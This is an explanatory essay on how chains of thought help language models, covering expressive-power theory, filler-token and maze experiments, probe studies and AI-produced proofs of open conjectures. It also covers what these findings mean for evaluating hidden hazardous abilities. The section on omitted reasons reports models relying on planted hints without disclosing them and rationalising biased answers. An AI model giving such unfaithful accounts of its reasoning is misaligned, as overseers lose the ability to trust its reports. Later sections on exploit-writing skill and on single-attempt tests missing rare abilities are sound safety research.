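A transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can build only on the layers below it. A model with 48 layers can perform roughly 48 operations in sequence before it has to produce a token. It can do many operations in parallel within each layer, but it cannot add layers for a harder problem. Writing out a chain of thought gets around this limit because each token the model writes enters the stack again at the bottom. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), T written steps raise the number of sequential computations from a constant, set by the model's depth, to T.

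Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE. Someone swaps the first and second cups, then the second and third, then the first and fifth. The order becomes BACDE, then BCADE, then ECADB. A model that writes out the order after each swap makes one small change at a time, however long the list, while a model that answers immediately has to combine all the swaps within its fixed stack of layers.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much a chain of thought adds to a transformer's expressive power at different lengths. In the table, n is the length of the input.

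| Steps written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve in parallel |
| About log n | Little more, with no concrete problem known to benefit |
| About n | Any task that requires tracking a fixed set of states, such as the order of the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Everything an ordinary algorithm can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of n |

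The differences between the rows depend on conjectures, unproved but widely accepted, about how hard certain problems are. Some of the proofs also assume a slightly idealized transformer. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without chains of thought in the first row.

The limit in the first row applies to inputs of unlimited length, and a real model may be far from it. A model could combine neighboring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. For 1,000 swaps, this takes ten rounds, which might fit into 48 layers.

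Still, the theory identifies a real difference between a chain and the context a user supplies. Worked examples of other problems don't lift the limit, because a model that reads them and then answers immediately has no more layers than before. In-context learning from examples therefore can't replace a chain on long enough problems.

The theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but they don't show what a particular model has learned, and training may never find those weights. For instance, the theory doesn't rule out success on Koplow and colleagues' longer logic problems, which frontier models almost always failed without tools. The theory doesn't favor the acquisition reading either, because reinforcement learning changes a model's weights but not its architecture. A base model that writes out its steps therefore has the same theoretical power as a reasoning model.

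### Dots in place of words

A chain also gives the model more tokens to compute with, whatever the words are. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, isolated this effect by replacing the words with dots. They trained a 34-million-parameter model on a puzzle called 3SUM, in which the model must decide whether any three strings in a list of short digit strings add up to zero in every position, ignoring carries. The strings 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in zero. Half of the training examples contained the sum of every pair of strings before the answer, and the other half had dots instead.

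With lists of 12 strings, the model was always right when it had the dots. A model trained to answer immediately scored 66%, close to chance, even with five times as many training steps.

The dots help because the network computes at every position, even when the token there is meaningless. It can add one pair of strings at one dot and another pair at the next, then use all the sums in its answer. But a result from an upper layer cannot return to the bottom layer, because the next token is just another dot. Dots therefore allow more computation in parallel but no more sequential steps. In the theory, a transformer with dots stays in the first row of the table, so dots cannot replace the written orders in a long list of swaps.

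The dots also helped the small model only with some kinds of training. They gave it no advantage when it was trained on dots alone. They also didn't help in eight of nine runs where later steps in the written chains depended on earlier results, as steps in ordinary reasoning usually do. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, gained nothing from dots on standard tests.

Larger models have since become able to benefit from meaningless tokens without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked two large open models to solve small systems of equations without written working. Adding meaningless tokens before the answer raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The tokens also raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, from 31% to 46% when the team suppressed its usual chain of thought.

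The team could read intermediate values of the calculation from DeepSeek-V3's activations at the dots. When they replaced those activations with ones from a different system of equations, the model's answer changed 35% of the time, and in 6% of cases it became the answer to the other system. This shows that the model used what it had computed at the dots.

With dots instead of written working, the model seemed to spread its ordinary one-pass calculation over more positions. When it wrote out its working, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it down. On this task, at least, the written steps tracked the calculation rather than just taking up space.

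### Search logs from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) in Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested whether a chain of thought has to be relevant to the problem. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each chain was a log of A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell that looks most promising. Some models learned from mazes with correct paths and matching logs, while others learned from the same mazes and paths but with each log taken from a different maze. The team then trained both kinds further with GRPO, rewarding only correct paths.

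| Mazes and training data | Solved before GRPO | Solved after GRPO | Valid logs among solved mazes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching mazes, paths only | 10.0% | not tested | no logs |
| Branching mazes, own logs | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97%, 98% |
| Branching mazes, wrong logs | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0%, 0% |
| Cave-like mazes, own logs | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81%, 43% |
| Cave-like mazes, wrong logs | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0%, 0% |

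The logs helped the model enormously, even when they were about the wrong maze. In the cave-like mazes, reinforcement learning made the model much better at finding paths while its logs became less accurate. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the logs' consistency matters more than their meaning. When they swapped only some of the logs, the model's accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of wrong logs approached 100%. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue that calling such text "thinking" misleads researchers about how the models work.

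The experiment is strong evidence that a chain can improve answers without making sense to a reader, but it does not show that the model was merely retrieving patterns. The result is also hard to explain under the first reading, because a log of the wrong maze cannot guide the model to the path through the right one. The model may have used the irrelevant log as Pfau's model used dots, working out the path in its activations as it wrote, although the team did not test this.

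The validity standard was also strict, since a single illegal operation made a whole log invalid. These models first learned their chains by imitating an algorithm designed for conventional computers. A model like R1-Zero instead developed its chains through trial and error, which gives the text more opportunity to become useful to the model.

### Which steps affect the answer

How much the chain matters in large reasoning models depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small network that predicts a model's final answer from its activations partway through the chain. They used it on DeepSeek-R1 and on GPT-OSS, an open model with 120 billion parameters. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test that mostly requires recall, the probe could often predict the answer from the start. In 215 of R1's 522 chains, the probe's confidence stayed at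 90% or more throughout. In one of these, R1 wrote that it needed to recall a term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same.

On the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved gradually as R1 wrote more. Forcing R1 to answer early gave the same pattern. The contrast with easier questions was weaker for GPT-OSS, which still settled on its answers to the science questions somewhat before its text revealed them. Smaller models distilled from R1 depended more on their chains of thought even on MMLU, presumably because they could recall less.

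A gradual improvement shows that the model needs the chain, but it doesn't show whether the text supplies intermediate results or accumulates context until the model produces the right fact.

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested individual steps by slightly changing the numbers in a step and measuring how much the model's confidence in its final answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, because a step can seem unimportant when other steps contain the same information. A step's score is the average size of the two changes. If confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.93 in the first test and from 0.40 to 0.10 in the second, the score is (0.02 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.16.

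On competition mathematics, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi K2.6, one of the largest open models, scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those written by a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from another large model's chains largely preserved its accuracy, but removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

Changing numbers tests calculations better than it tests plans. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) instead had a model rewrite its chain of thought 100 times from each sentence onward. They compared the answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a sentence with a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the most influence on the answer, and calculations had less.

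One of their problems shows why. The model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It notes that a base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, and multiplies by five to get 20. Once it has chosen this approach, the multiplication follows automatically. (The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits.) When the team interrupted the model and made it answer immediately, calculations seemed the most important, because the model had not yet carried out its plans.

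The main analysis covered only 20 chains from one distilled model with 14 billion parameters, but its method is probably more reliable than editing chains by hand. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that inserting text the model had not written had small and unstable effects on its decisions, compared with resampling until the model produced a suitable sentence itself. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains, so researchers can apply these methods only to open models.

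### Changes of course

The influence of sentences in which a model reconsiders its work is relevant to the best-known feature of these chains, the "aha moment". DeepSeek's team highlighted a passage in which R1-Zero interrupted itself with "Wait" and reconsidered its approach. If reinforcement learning taught models to notice and correct their own mistakes, that would be a good candidate for a new ability.

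*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that such changes of strategy were rare and usually accompanied wrong answers. The researchers trained small Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, and the smallest also on cryptic crosswords and the sliding-car puzzle Rush Hour. They collected over a million chains from successive stages of training and used GPT-4o to identify those in which the model switched strategies. GPT-4o found a switch in about 6% of them, and switches did not become more helpful as training went on.

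For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy was 2.6% in chains with a change of strategy and 16.4% in the rest. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because about five in six changes occurred in Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved. On MATH-500 alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduced the difference from 18 points to about eight. The remaining difference does not show that changing strategy lowered accuracy, because a model is more likely to change strategy when an attempt is already going badly.

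Boppana and colleagues found that passages of reconsideration, backtracking or sudden realization in R1 were about twice as frequent in chains where the probe was less confident. This suggests that the passages reflect real uncertainty and are not just a habit of style, though they did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction. The finding is also compatible with that of Bogdan and colleagues, who measured how much a sentence changed the answer, for better or worse.

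Prompting the models to reconsider worked better than leaving them to do so on their own. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro cued the smallest model to reconsider and try again, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The model corrected about 51,000 wrong answers and changed about 23,500 right ones to wrong. Like the opening cues that improved base models, this suggests that the model can do better than it usually does, although some of the gain may come from having more room to work.

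The study provides less evidence about leading reasoning models than its title implies. Training raised the smallest model's score on MATH-500 only from 31% to 35%, so it had hardly become a reasoning model. The researchers also tested R1, but they give two incompatible figures for how often it changed strategy, at most 0.25% in one place and about 5% in another. R1 scored around 54%, whereas DeepSeek reported 97% on the same problems, so something in the setup probably lowered its score.

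### Reasons the chain leaves out

Most of the evidence that chains are unfaithful comes from experiments with hints. In a typical version, described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the researchers record a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. They then ask the question again and add a remark such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is an option the model did not choose. If the model switches to B and its chain never mentions the professor, they count the chain as unfaithful.

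Chen, Benton and others at Anthropic ran tests of this kind on reasoning models in 2025. According to Brauer and colleagues, the models often failed to mention hints they had relied on. The disclosure rate was frequently below 20%, but much higher in some settings. It also depends heavily on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Silence about a helpful hint is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, because the model may have reached the same answer without using the hint.

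Unfaithful chains also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models given ordinary questions sometimes justified answers that came from an unstated bias, or used clearly illogical shortcuts. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models but still did this. The reward in their training usually depends on the final answer, so it does little to encourage faithfulness. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning model, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning encourages faithful chains.

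A chain of thought can leave out the model's reasons and still be necessary for reaching the answer. This weakens the argument of Bonial and colleagues, who cite unfaithfulness as a reason to think that reasoning models do nothing fundamentally new. In *Thought Branches*, hints that the chain never mentioned had a subtle, cumulative influence on what the model wrote, and the influence persisted after the researchers removed the hint. The chain therefore helped produce the answer, even though it was a poor report of why the model chose it. Hint experiments also mostly use multiple-choice questions, where a model can switch to another option without working anything out, so they reveal little about problems whose answers depend on a long series of intermediate results.

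A readable and correct chain isn't always evidence of reasoning, either. It may have little to do with the answer, as in many of R1's responses to general-knowledge questions. Even then, the model may have reasoned in its activations.

Showing that a model needs its chain of thought to reach an answer also does not refute the in-context-learning account in its broad form. Each step can be a familiar pattern even if the model could not complete the whole sequence in one pass, as in the cups example. Even a perfectly faithful chain would not prove that the model had reasoned in a new way, because a chain that copied out a memorized solution line by line would also accurately show how the model reached its answer.

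## Unsolved research problems as evidence

The answer to a problem that nobody had solved cannot have leaked into a model's training data the way benchmark answers may have. In 2026, language models solved many such problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Most of the proofs are too new or too long for anyone to say where their ideas came from. The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is an exception, because four specialists worked through it and wrote a guide that compares each step with earlier work.

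### Influential bits and quantum speedups

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked when a quantum computer can answer a yes-or-no question by reading far less of its input than an ordinary computer must. Famous quantum speedups, such as Peter Shor's method for factoring large numbers, depend on a rare pattern in the input. Aaronson and Ambainis suspected that the advantage is modest on random inputs, which almost never have such a pattern.

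They turned this into a question about polynomials. According to a theorem from 1998, if a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, the probability that it answers yes is a polynomial in the input bits with a degree of at most 2T. The influence of a bit is the squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the announcement by the startup Physical Superintelligence, gives this example, where each x is 0 or 1:

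p = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes p by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes p by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is half of 0.04, or 0.02.

The conjecture is that, for any polynomial of degree d and variance V whose values stay between 0 and 1, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of V/d, however many bits there are. If so, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one by repeatedly reading the most influential bit and fixing its value until the polynomial is nearly constant. The best earlier bound for general polynomials shrank exponentially as the degree rose. The paper behind the announcement, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026), proves that some bit has an influence of at least a constant times V^2.5/d⁶.

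### How the proof works

Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) present the specialists' guide in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*. They took no payment from PSI or Anthropic, but used Anthropic's public models while preparing the guide.

The proof starts from certificates. An ordinary certificate is a set of input bits that determines the answer whatever the other bits are. A fractional certificate gives each bit a weight. If changing some of the bits changes the polynomial's value, the weights of those bits must add up to at least the size of the change. Other researchers had already proved that a polynomial of this kind always has fractional certificates with a total weight of at most a constant times d². The proof uses the degree only in this step.

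The next step turns the polynomial into a yes-or-no function by asking whether its value exceeds some threshold. The central inequality applies to any yes-or-no function that isn't constant:

largest influence ≥ 4 × (average of 1/cost for yes-inputs) × (average of 1/cost for no-inputs)

Each average runs over all inputs and counts those with the other answer as zero. If the function returns the first bit, every certificate can have size 1 and each average is 1/2. The bound is then 4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the influence of that bit.

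The averages are necessary because inputs close to the threshold have certificates with a very high cost. These inputs would make a bound based on the highest cost useless, but they add almost nothing to an average of 1/cost.

The proof of the inequality pairs each yes-input with each no-input. Each pair requires another yes-input that differs from the no-input in few bits, none of them from a forbidden set. Blanc and colleagues can give a short elementary proof that suitable choices exist when no bits are forbidden, but they know of no similar argument for the full version. The actual proof adds up every possible rearrangement of the yes-inputs with plus and minus signs, so that many cancel. Blanc and colleagues call this signed sum "the magical step". Any rearrangement that survives the cancellation can be repaired to avoid the forbidden bits.

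### Known and new ideas in the proof

Turturean describes the proof as "elementary, with steps inspired by works of others". Fractional certificates for yes-or-no functions date from the 2010s, and Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang connected them to this conjecture in 2023. The cancellation argument generalizes a lemma that David Reimer published in 2000.

Lovett and Zhang had also proposed a plan for a proof, but it relied on an inequality that turned out to be false. Their inequality included only the number of votes needed to certify one of the two answers. Suppose 1,024 tribes have ten voters each, and the result is yes if at least one tribe unanimously votes yes. Ten votes are enough to certify a yes, but changing one vote changes the result only about once in 1,400 elections. If each tribe gains a member and the number of tribes doubles, certifying a yes takes one more vote, while each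 vote's influence roughly halves. Being able to certify one answer with few votes therefore doesn't guarantee that any vote is influential. Certifying a no takes at least one vote from every tribe, and the new inequality includes that number as well.

Blanc and colleagues note that a bound using the highest costs for both answers already followed from a 2005 result. The use of averages was new, and as far as they know, nobody had proved the inequality even for ordinary certificates. They told PSI that the proof "draws on and extends several lines of work" and brings everything together "in a rather magical way".

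A second proof helps to identify the missing piece. Four days after PSI's announcement, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) derived the conjecture by a different route in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*. They took only a special case of the inequality from Turturean's proof and completed the argument with an existing framework. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that people would very likely have found a proof themselves given some more years.

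According to the specialists, the proof combines known ideas in a new way and also required extending them substantially. The same is true of many good proofs by people.

### The three-day run

David Turturean, a researcher at PSI, set the scope of the problem and built a harness, software that runs many copies of a model and coordinates their work. The copies searched the literature, proposed and tested ideas, and supervised one another. According to Turturean, AI models produced the mathematical statements in the paper. A model also wrote the first draft, which he edited.

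According to his timeline, the copies began by finding Reimer's lemma and a related inequality in the literature, and set out to extend these to fractional certificates. They proposed the central inequality before they could prove it and came up with the cancellation argument later. On the third day they had a complete proof, which passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. This version guaranteed an influence of only about (V/d)²². The system improved the exponent to 11 and then to 7 after PSI asked it to continue with related open problems.

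This record is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model only retrieves solutions, because the system chose an intermediate goal that nobody had reached and then found a way to reach it. But it also fits context-directed extrapolation well, since the system began by filling its context with relevant results and then extended them.

### Proofs that await an explanation

For other famous results of 2026, experts know that the proofs are correct but can say much less about the ideas in them.

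In 1957, Warren Hirsch proposed that a polyhedron with n faces in d dimensions always has a path of at most n − d edges between any two corners. A cube has six faces in three dimensions, and three edges are enough to connect any two of its corners. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded the limit by only about 5%. Mathematicians then asked whether any polynomial in n and d could be a limit. In November 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that no polynomial can.

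The question matters for linear programming, the problem of finding the best solution under linear constraints. The simplex method, a standard approach, moves from corner to corner, so its traditional form cannot always finish in polynomial time. The same OpenAI release included a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which mathematicians had been seeking for decades. The number of arithmetic steps in such an algorithm doesn't grow with the number of digits in the data.

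In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls leading a public online collaboration in 2010 to prove or disprove the conjecture. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some researchers expected it to be true and others expected it to be false, while most would not have bet either way. The model therefore couldn't have picked up the right answer from expert consensus, as it might have with the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Huiberts had not read the disproof when she wrote this, but she believed it because it had passed verification in Lean.

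The Riemann hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) gives a version for general readers in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. In this version, the number of primes up to n is very close to what it would be if each integer x had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime, with an error never much larger than the square root of n. Up to one million, this rule predicts about 78,600 primes, and the actual number is 78,498.

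Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. He released the proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians then confirmed it with several proof checkers. Aaronson expects mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas. Until they do, nobody can judge whether the proof contains a new method or an enormous amount of work with familiar ones.

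Another proof shows how hard it is to judge originality from first impressions. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimization problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for many years. On the night of the release, she complained that OpenAI's proof read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics" and that it mentioned earlier research without explaining its relevance. A proof can be hard to follow because its ideas are unfamiliar or just because it is badly explained. Aaronson wrote the next day that humans apparently understood almost none of the 372 results yet.

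### Research without a proof checker

Models have done much worse on open-ended questions in AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes tests based on two unpublished papers. Agents received each paper's central question, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

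These tests also rule out recall of the answer, and the models largely failed them. One likely reason is that a proof checker can quickly check whether a mathematical step is valid, whereas an experiment in AI research is slow and expensive and can give ambiguous results. A researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running. These failures fit the account's prediction that models have trouble when they lack a suitable pattern to extend.

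But the comparison with mathematics is uneven. The study covered only two research questions, and at least two of the mathematical results came from internal models that the public cannot use. The standard was also high, because the questions came from high-quality papers and the papers' authors did the grading. Most human researchers would probably also fail if they had six days to answer someone else's question. In mathematics, the public sees mainly the successes. Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October release and assumed that the company had tried it. Without a list of failed attempts, outsiders cannot calculate a success rate.

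### What closed systems leave unknown

| | Aaronson-Ambainis | Polynomial Hirsch | Riemann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Non-public Anthropic model | Unnamed internal OpenAI model | Claude |
| Known tools | Many coordinated copies, literature search, Lean | Lean | Lean |
| Human contribution | Scoped the problem, built the harness, edited the paper | Not disclosed | An Anthropic mathematician worked with the model |
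| Base model and training data | Not public | Not public | Not public |

Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing the disproof took, what it asked the model to do, or how much its researchers steered the work. Much more has been disclosed about the work on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, but Aaronson says he doesn't know how much the harness contributed compared with the model.

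Search and checking can greatly raise a system's success rate without improving the underlying model. Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas, and a model has a 1% chance of proving each one on a single attempt. The chance that it proves all ten in one pass is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If the system instead makes 500 attempts at each lemma and a checker picks out any that succeed, it has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, chance of proving a given lemma and about a 94% chance of proving all ten.

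A published proof is therefore closer to pass@k with a very large k than to a single answer. It shows what a whole system can reach but doesn't measure the model's reliability. The calculation also assumes that someone has already chosen the right ten lemmas. A proof checker can't choose them, and in Turturean's timeline the models did so themselves.

For the same reason, these results don't distinguish the elicitation reading from the acquisition reading. Doing so would require running the base model in the same harness, with the same literature and amount of compute, to see whether it also found a proof. If it did, reinforcement learning might only have made the search more efficient. If it failed across many runs, reinforcement learning probably added something, though the base model might simply be worse at using the harness. Only the developers can run this comparison, and they would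 also have to publish what mathematics and formal proofs the base model was trained on.

### Whether "extrapolation" still excludes anything

Bonial and colleagues explicitly excluded future methods and agent systems from their claim, so these results don't contradict what their paper literally says. The Bath press release's forecast about complex reasoning skills was less carefully worded, and systems built on language models now have such skills, whatever combination of size, training and tools produced them.

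The argument that a user has to supply examples of the solution also fails here, because nobody could have supplied a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture as an example. The system found its own context in the literature, and none of that material contained the answer.

A defender can still call the model's proof an extrapolation, but that would not identify a limit specific to language models, because mathematicians normally work the same way. The model extended Reimer's lemma and fractional certificates, which were both in the literature. The short proof by Huffstutler and colleagues is also an extrapolation by that standard, and arguably a smaller one, because they combined an existing framework with an inequality that the AI system had found.

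The distinction between understanding and applying also becomes difficult to maintain. When the PSI system carried Reimer's lemma over to fractional certificates, it applied a known idea where nobody had applied it before, much like the linguist with an undescribed language. If this does not count as application, proponents of the account need to specify what a model would have to do differently.

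A stricter version of the account could make a testable prediction, for example that a model can combine and extend ideas from its training data but cannot replace an essential one that is missing. To test this, a developer could remove Reimer's lemma and everything based on it from both the training data and the search tool, then run the system again. If the system without the lemma failed repeatedly while one with it succeeded, the stricter version would gain support. If the system without the lemma reinvented it or found another route, the term "extrapolation" would be too broad to rule out much.

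## What follows for hidden dangerous abilities

The 2024 experiments were partly a response to the fear that a dangerous ability might emerge unnoticed as models grow. Lu and colleagues call such possibilities "latent hazardous abilities", and their main examples are reasoning and planning. Their argument against them has four steps:

1. What looks like reasoning in a language model is in-context learning, helped by memory and linguistic skill.
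2. In-context learning improves predictably as models grow, and the user directs it through the prompt.
3. Making models larger will therefore not produce latent hazardous abilities.
4. The abilities of language models therefore do not support the fear of an existential threat.

Lu and colleagues qualify this conclusion. They warn that people can still misuse language models to write fake news or phishing messages. They do not claim that future AI systems could never pose an existential threat, and they want safety research to continue. The University of Bath went further in its press release, calling the models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". In the same release, co-author Harish Tayyar Madabushi said it would be premature to regulate AI over perceived existential threats.

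The first step is hard to confirm or refute for reasoning models, because almost any success can count as extrapolation under the broad form of the account. But the later steps have problems even if the first is true.

### Predictable and directed by the user

In-context learning improves steadily with model size. Bonial and colleagues explain emergent abilities as in-context learning that grows until it reaches a critical point, where the model can solve a specific task. Someone who followed the steady improvement would expect models to solve more tasks, but would not know which ones or when.

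When a preprint of the 2024 paper appeared in 2023, one reader argued online that the findings should make people more worried. The reader reasoned that if prompts bring out most of a model's abilities, cleverer prompts might bring out much stronger ones without further training. The reader also pointed out that in-context learning had seemed impossible before 2020.

One of the paper's authors replied that the paper was about a narrower fear, that models can plan or reason independently of what their prompts explicitly require. The author said the results gave no reason to think they can, and added that tasks a model can solve through prompting are not really emergent, including any that people discover later.

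Later evidence supports the reader's point about prompts, since one base model matched its reinforcement-trained version on competition problems when given just a two-token opening. The author's point about future tasks is true by definition and offers little reassurance. If a model turned out to be able to help design a weapon when asked, calling that ability in-context learning would not make it less dangerous or mean that anyone had predicted it.

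### What a failed test shows

The argument also depends on tests detecting any hazardous ability the model has. The 2024 study gave its largest models one attempt at each question. If the elicitation reading is right, many of a base model's abilities show up only with repeated sampling, so such a test would miss them.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain ability, and that a model with the ability would show it in 1% of attempts. After n failures in a row, the probability that the model has the ability is

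0.99ⁿ / (0.99ⁿ + 1)

| Failed attempts | Probability that the model has the ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 49.7% |
| 100 | 26.8% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

A single failure is almost no evidence that a model lacks an ability. Five hundred failures on the same prompt are strong evidence that the model rarely shows the ability with that prompt, but a different prompt might bring it out much more often.

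Tests of computer security skills show the same problem. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 found previously unknown flaws in 5% of real software projects with one attempt at each, and in over 33% with 30 attempts. If every project had offered the same 5% chance, 30 attempts would have succeeded in about 79% of them (1 − 0.95³⁰), so the successes must have been concentrated in some projects. A single attempt still missed most of what the model could find. Repeated runs also revealed impressive performance from models several generations older.

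A rare ability is most dangerous when someone can quickly pick out the successes. An attacker, for example, can run the programs a model writes and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants a model to plan a long deception has no quick way to test the plans, so an ability that appears once in a thousand attempts would be much less useful.

### Skills that later training adds

On the acquisition reading, an accurate test of a model can go out of date when the model is trained further. In the Manufactoria experiment, for example, an evaluator who tested the starting model thoroughly would have reached correct conclusions that no longer held after training.

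On either reading, the 2024 tests are therefore weaker evidence that models lack hidden abilities. The tests may have missed existing abilities that reinforcement learning elicits, and because they were run on earlier models, they cannot rule out skills that it adds. The third step also covers only model size, not new kinds of training.

Part of the argument still holds because reinforcement learning is deliberate. Developers choose the problems, write the checks that determine the reward and can test the model afterwards. In the controlled experiments, skills spread mainly to closely related tasks, so training a model only on school mathematics is unlikely to give it a distant skill. This fits Iryna Gurevych's comment in the Bath press release that "we can control the learning process of LLMs very well after all".

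Developers have tried to use this control. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had researchers work on improving the model's ability to find and patch flaws while avoiding work that clearly favored attackers. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with ways to selectively reduce the model's security skills. Opus 4.7 is less capable in this area than Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from the same month, but Anthropic did not say in the announcement how much of the difference comes from those efforts.

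### Security skills that nobody explicitly trained

Mythos Preview is also the best-known case of a hazardous skill that training apparently did not target. Anthropic considered its security skills serious enough that it first released the model only to a limited group of partners, to find and fix flaws in important software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

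Carlini and colleagues asked models to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, for a set of Firefox flaws that the browser's developers have since fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Only a month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

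The word "explicitly" does not rule out related training. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 to find and patch flaws six months earlier, and Carlini and colleagues do not say whether Mythos Preview had similar training. They do say that the improvements that help a model patch flaws also help it exploit them. Writing exploits is also related to ordinary programming, which requires much of the same knowledge.

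Still, if the statement is accurate, exploit writing meets Lu and colleagues' condition that the model had no explicit training on the task. A defender of the account could call this only generalization over a narrow domain, but safety evaluators worry about steps like the one from repairing software to attacking it, however short they are. Anyone who classes that step as ordinary generalization has to accept that ordinary generalization can be hazardous.

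Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines how surprising the new skill was by combining about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, likewise describes a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

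Forecasters could therefore have predicted that security skills would improve, but not how soon. Anyone relying on the trend would have expected this level of skill around November 2026, but it appeared in April. The trend came from tracking security skills directly, and knowing that in-context learning improves with model size would not have produced even that forecast.

It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. After its release, 21 organizations recorded a sharp rise in serious flaws, but spending on the search also rose sharply, with Anthropic offering up to $100 million in usage credits. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program that people had already examined with other AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. If so, part of the apparent jump was an existing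 ability that few people had paid to use on a large scale.

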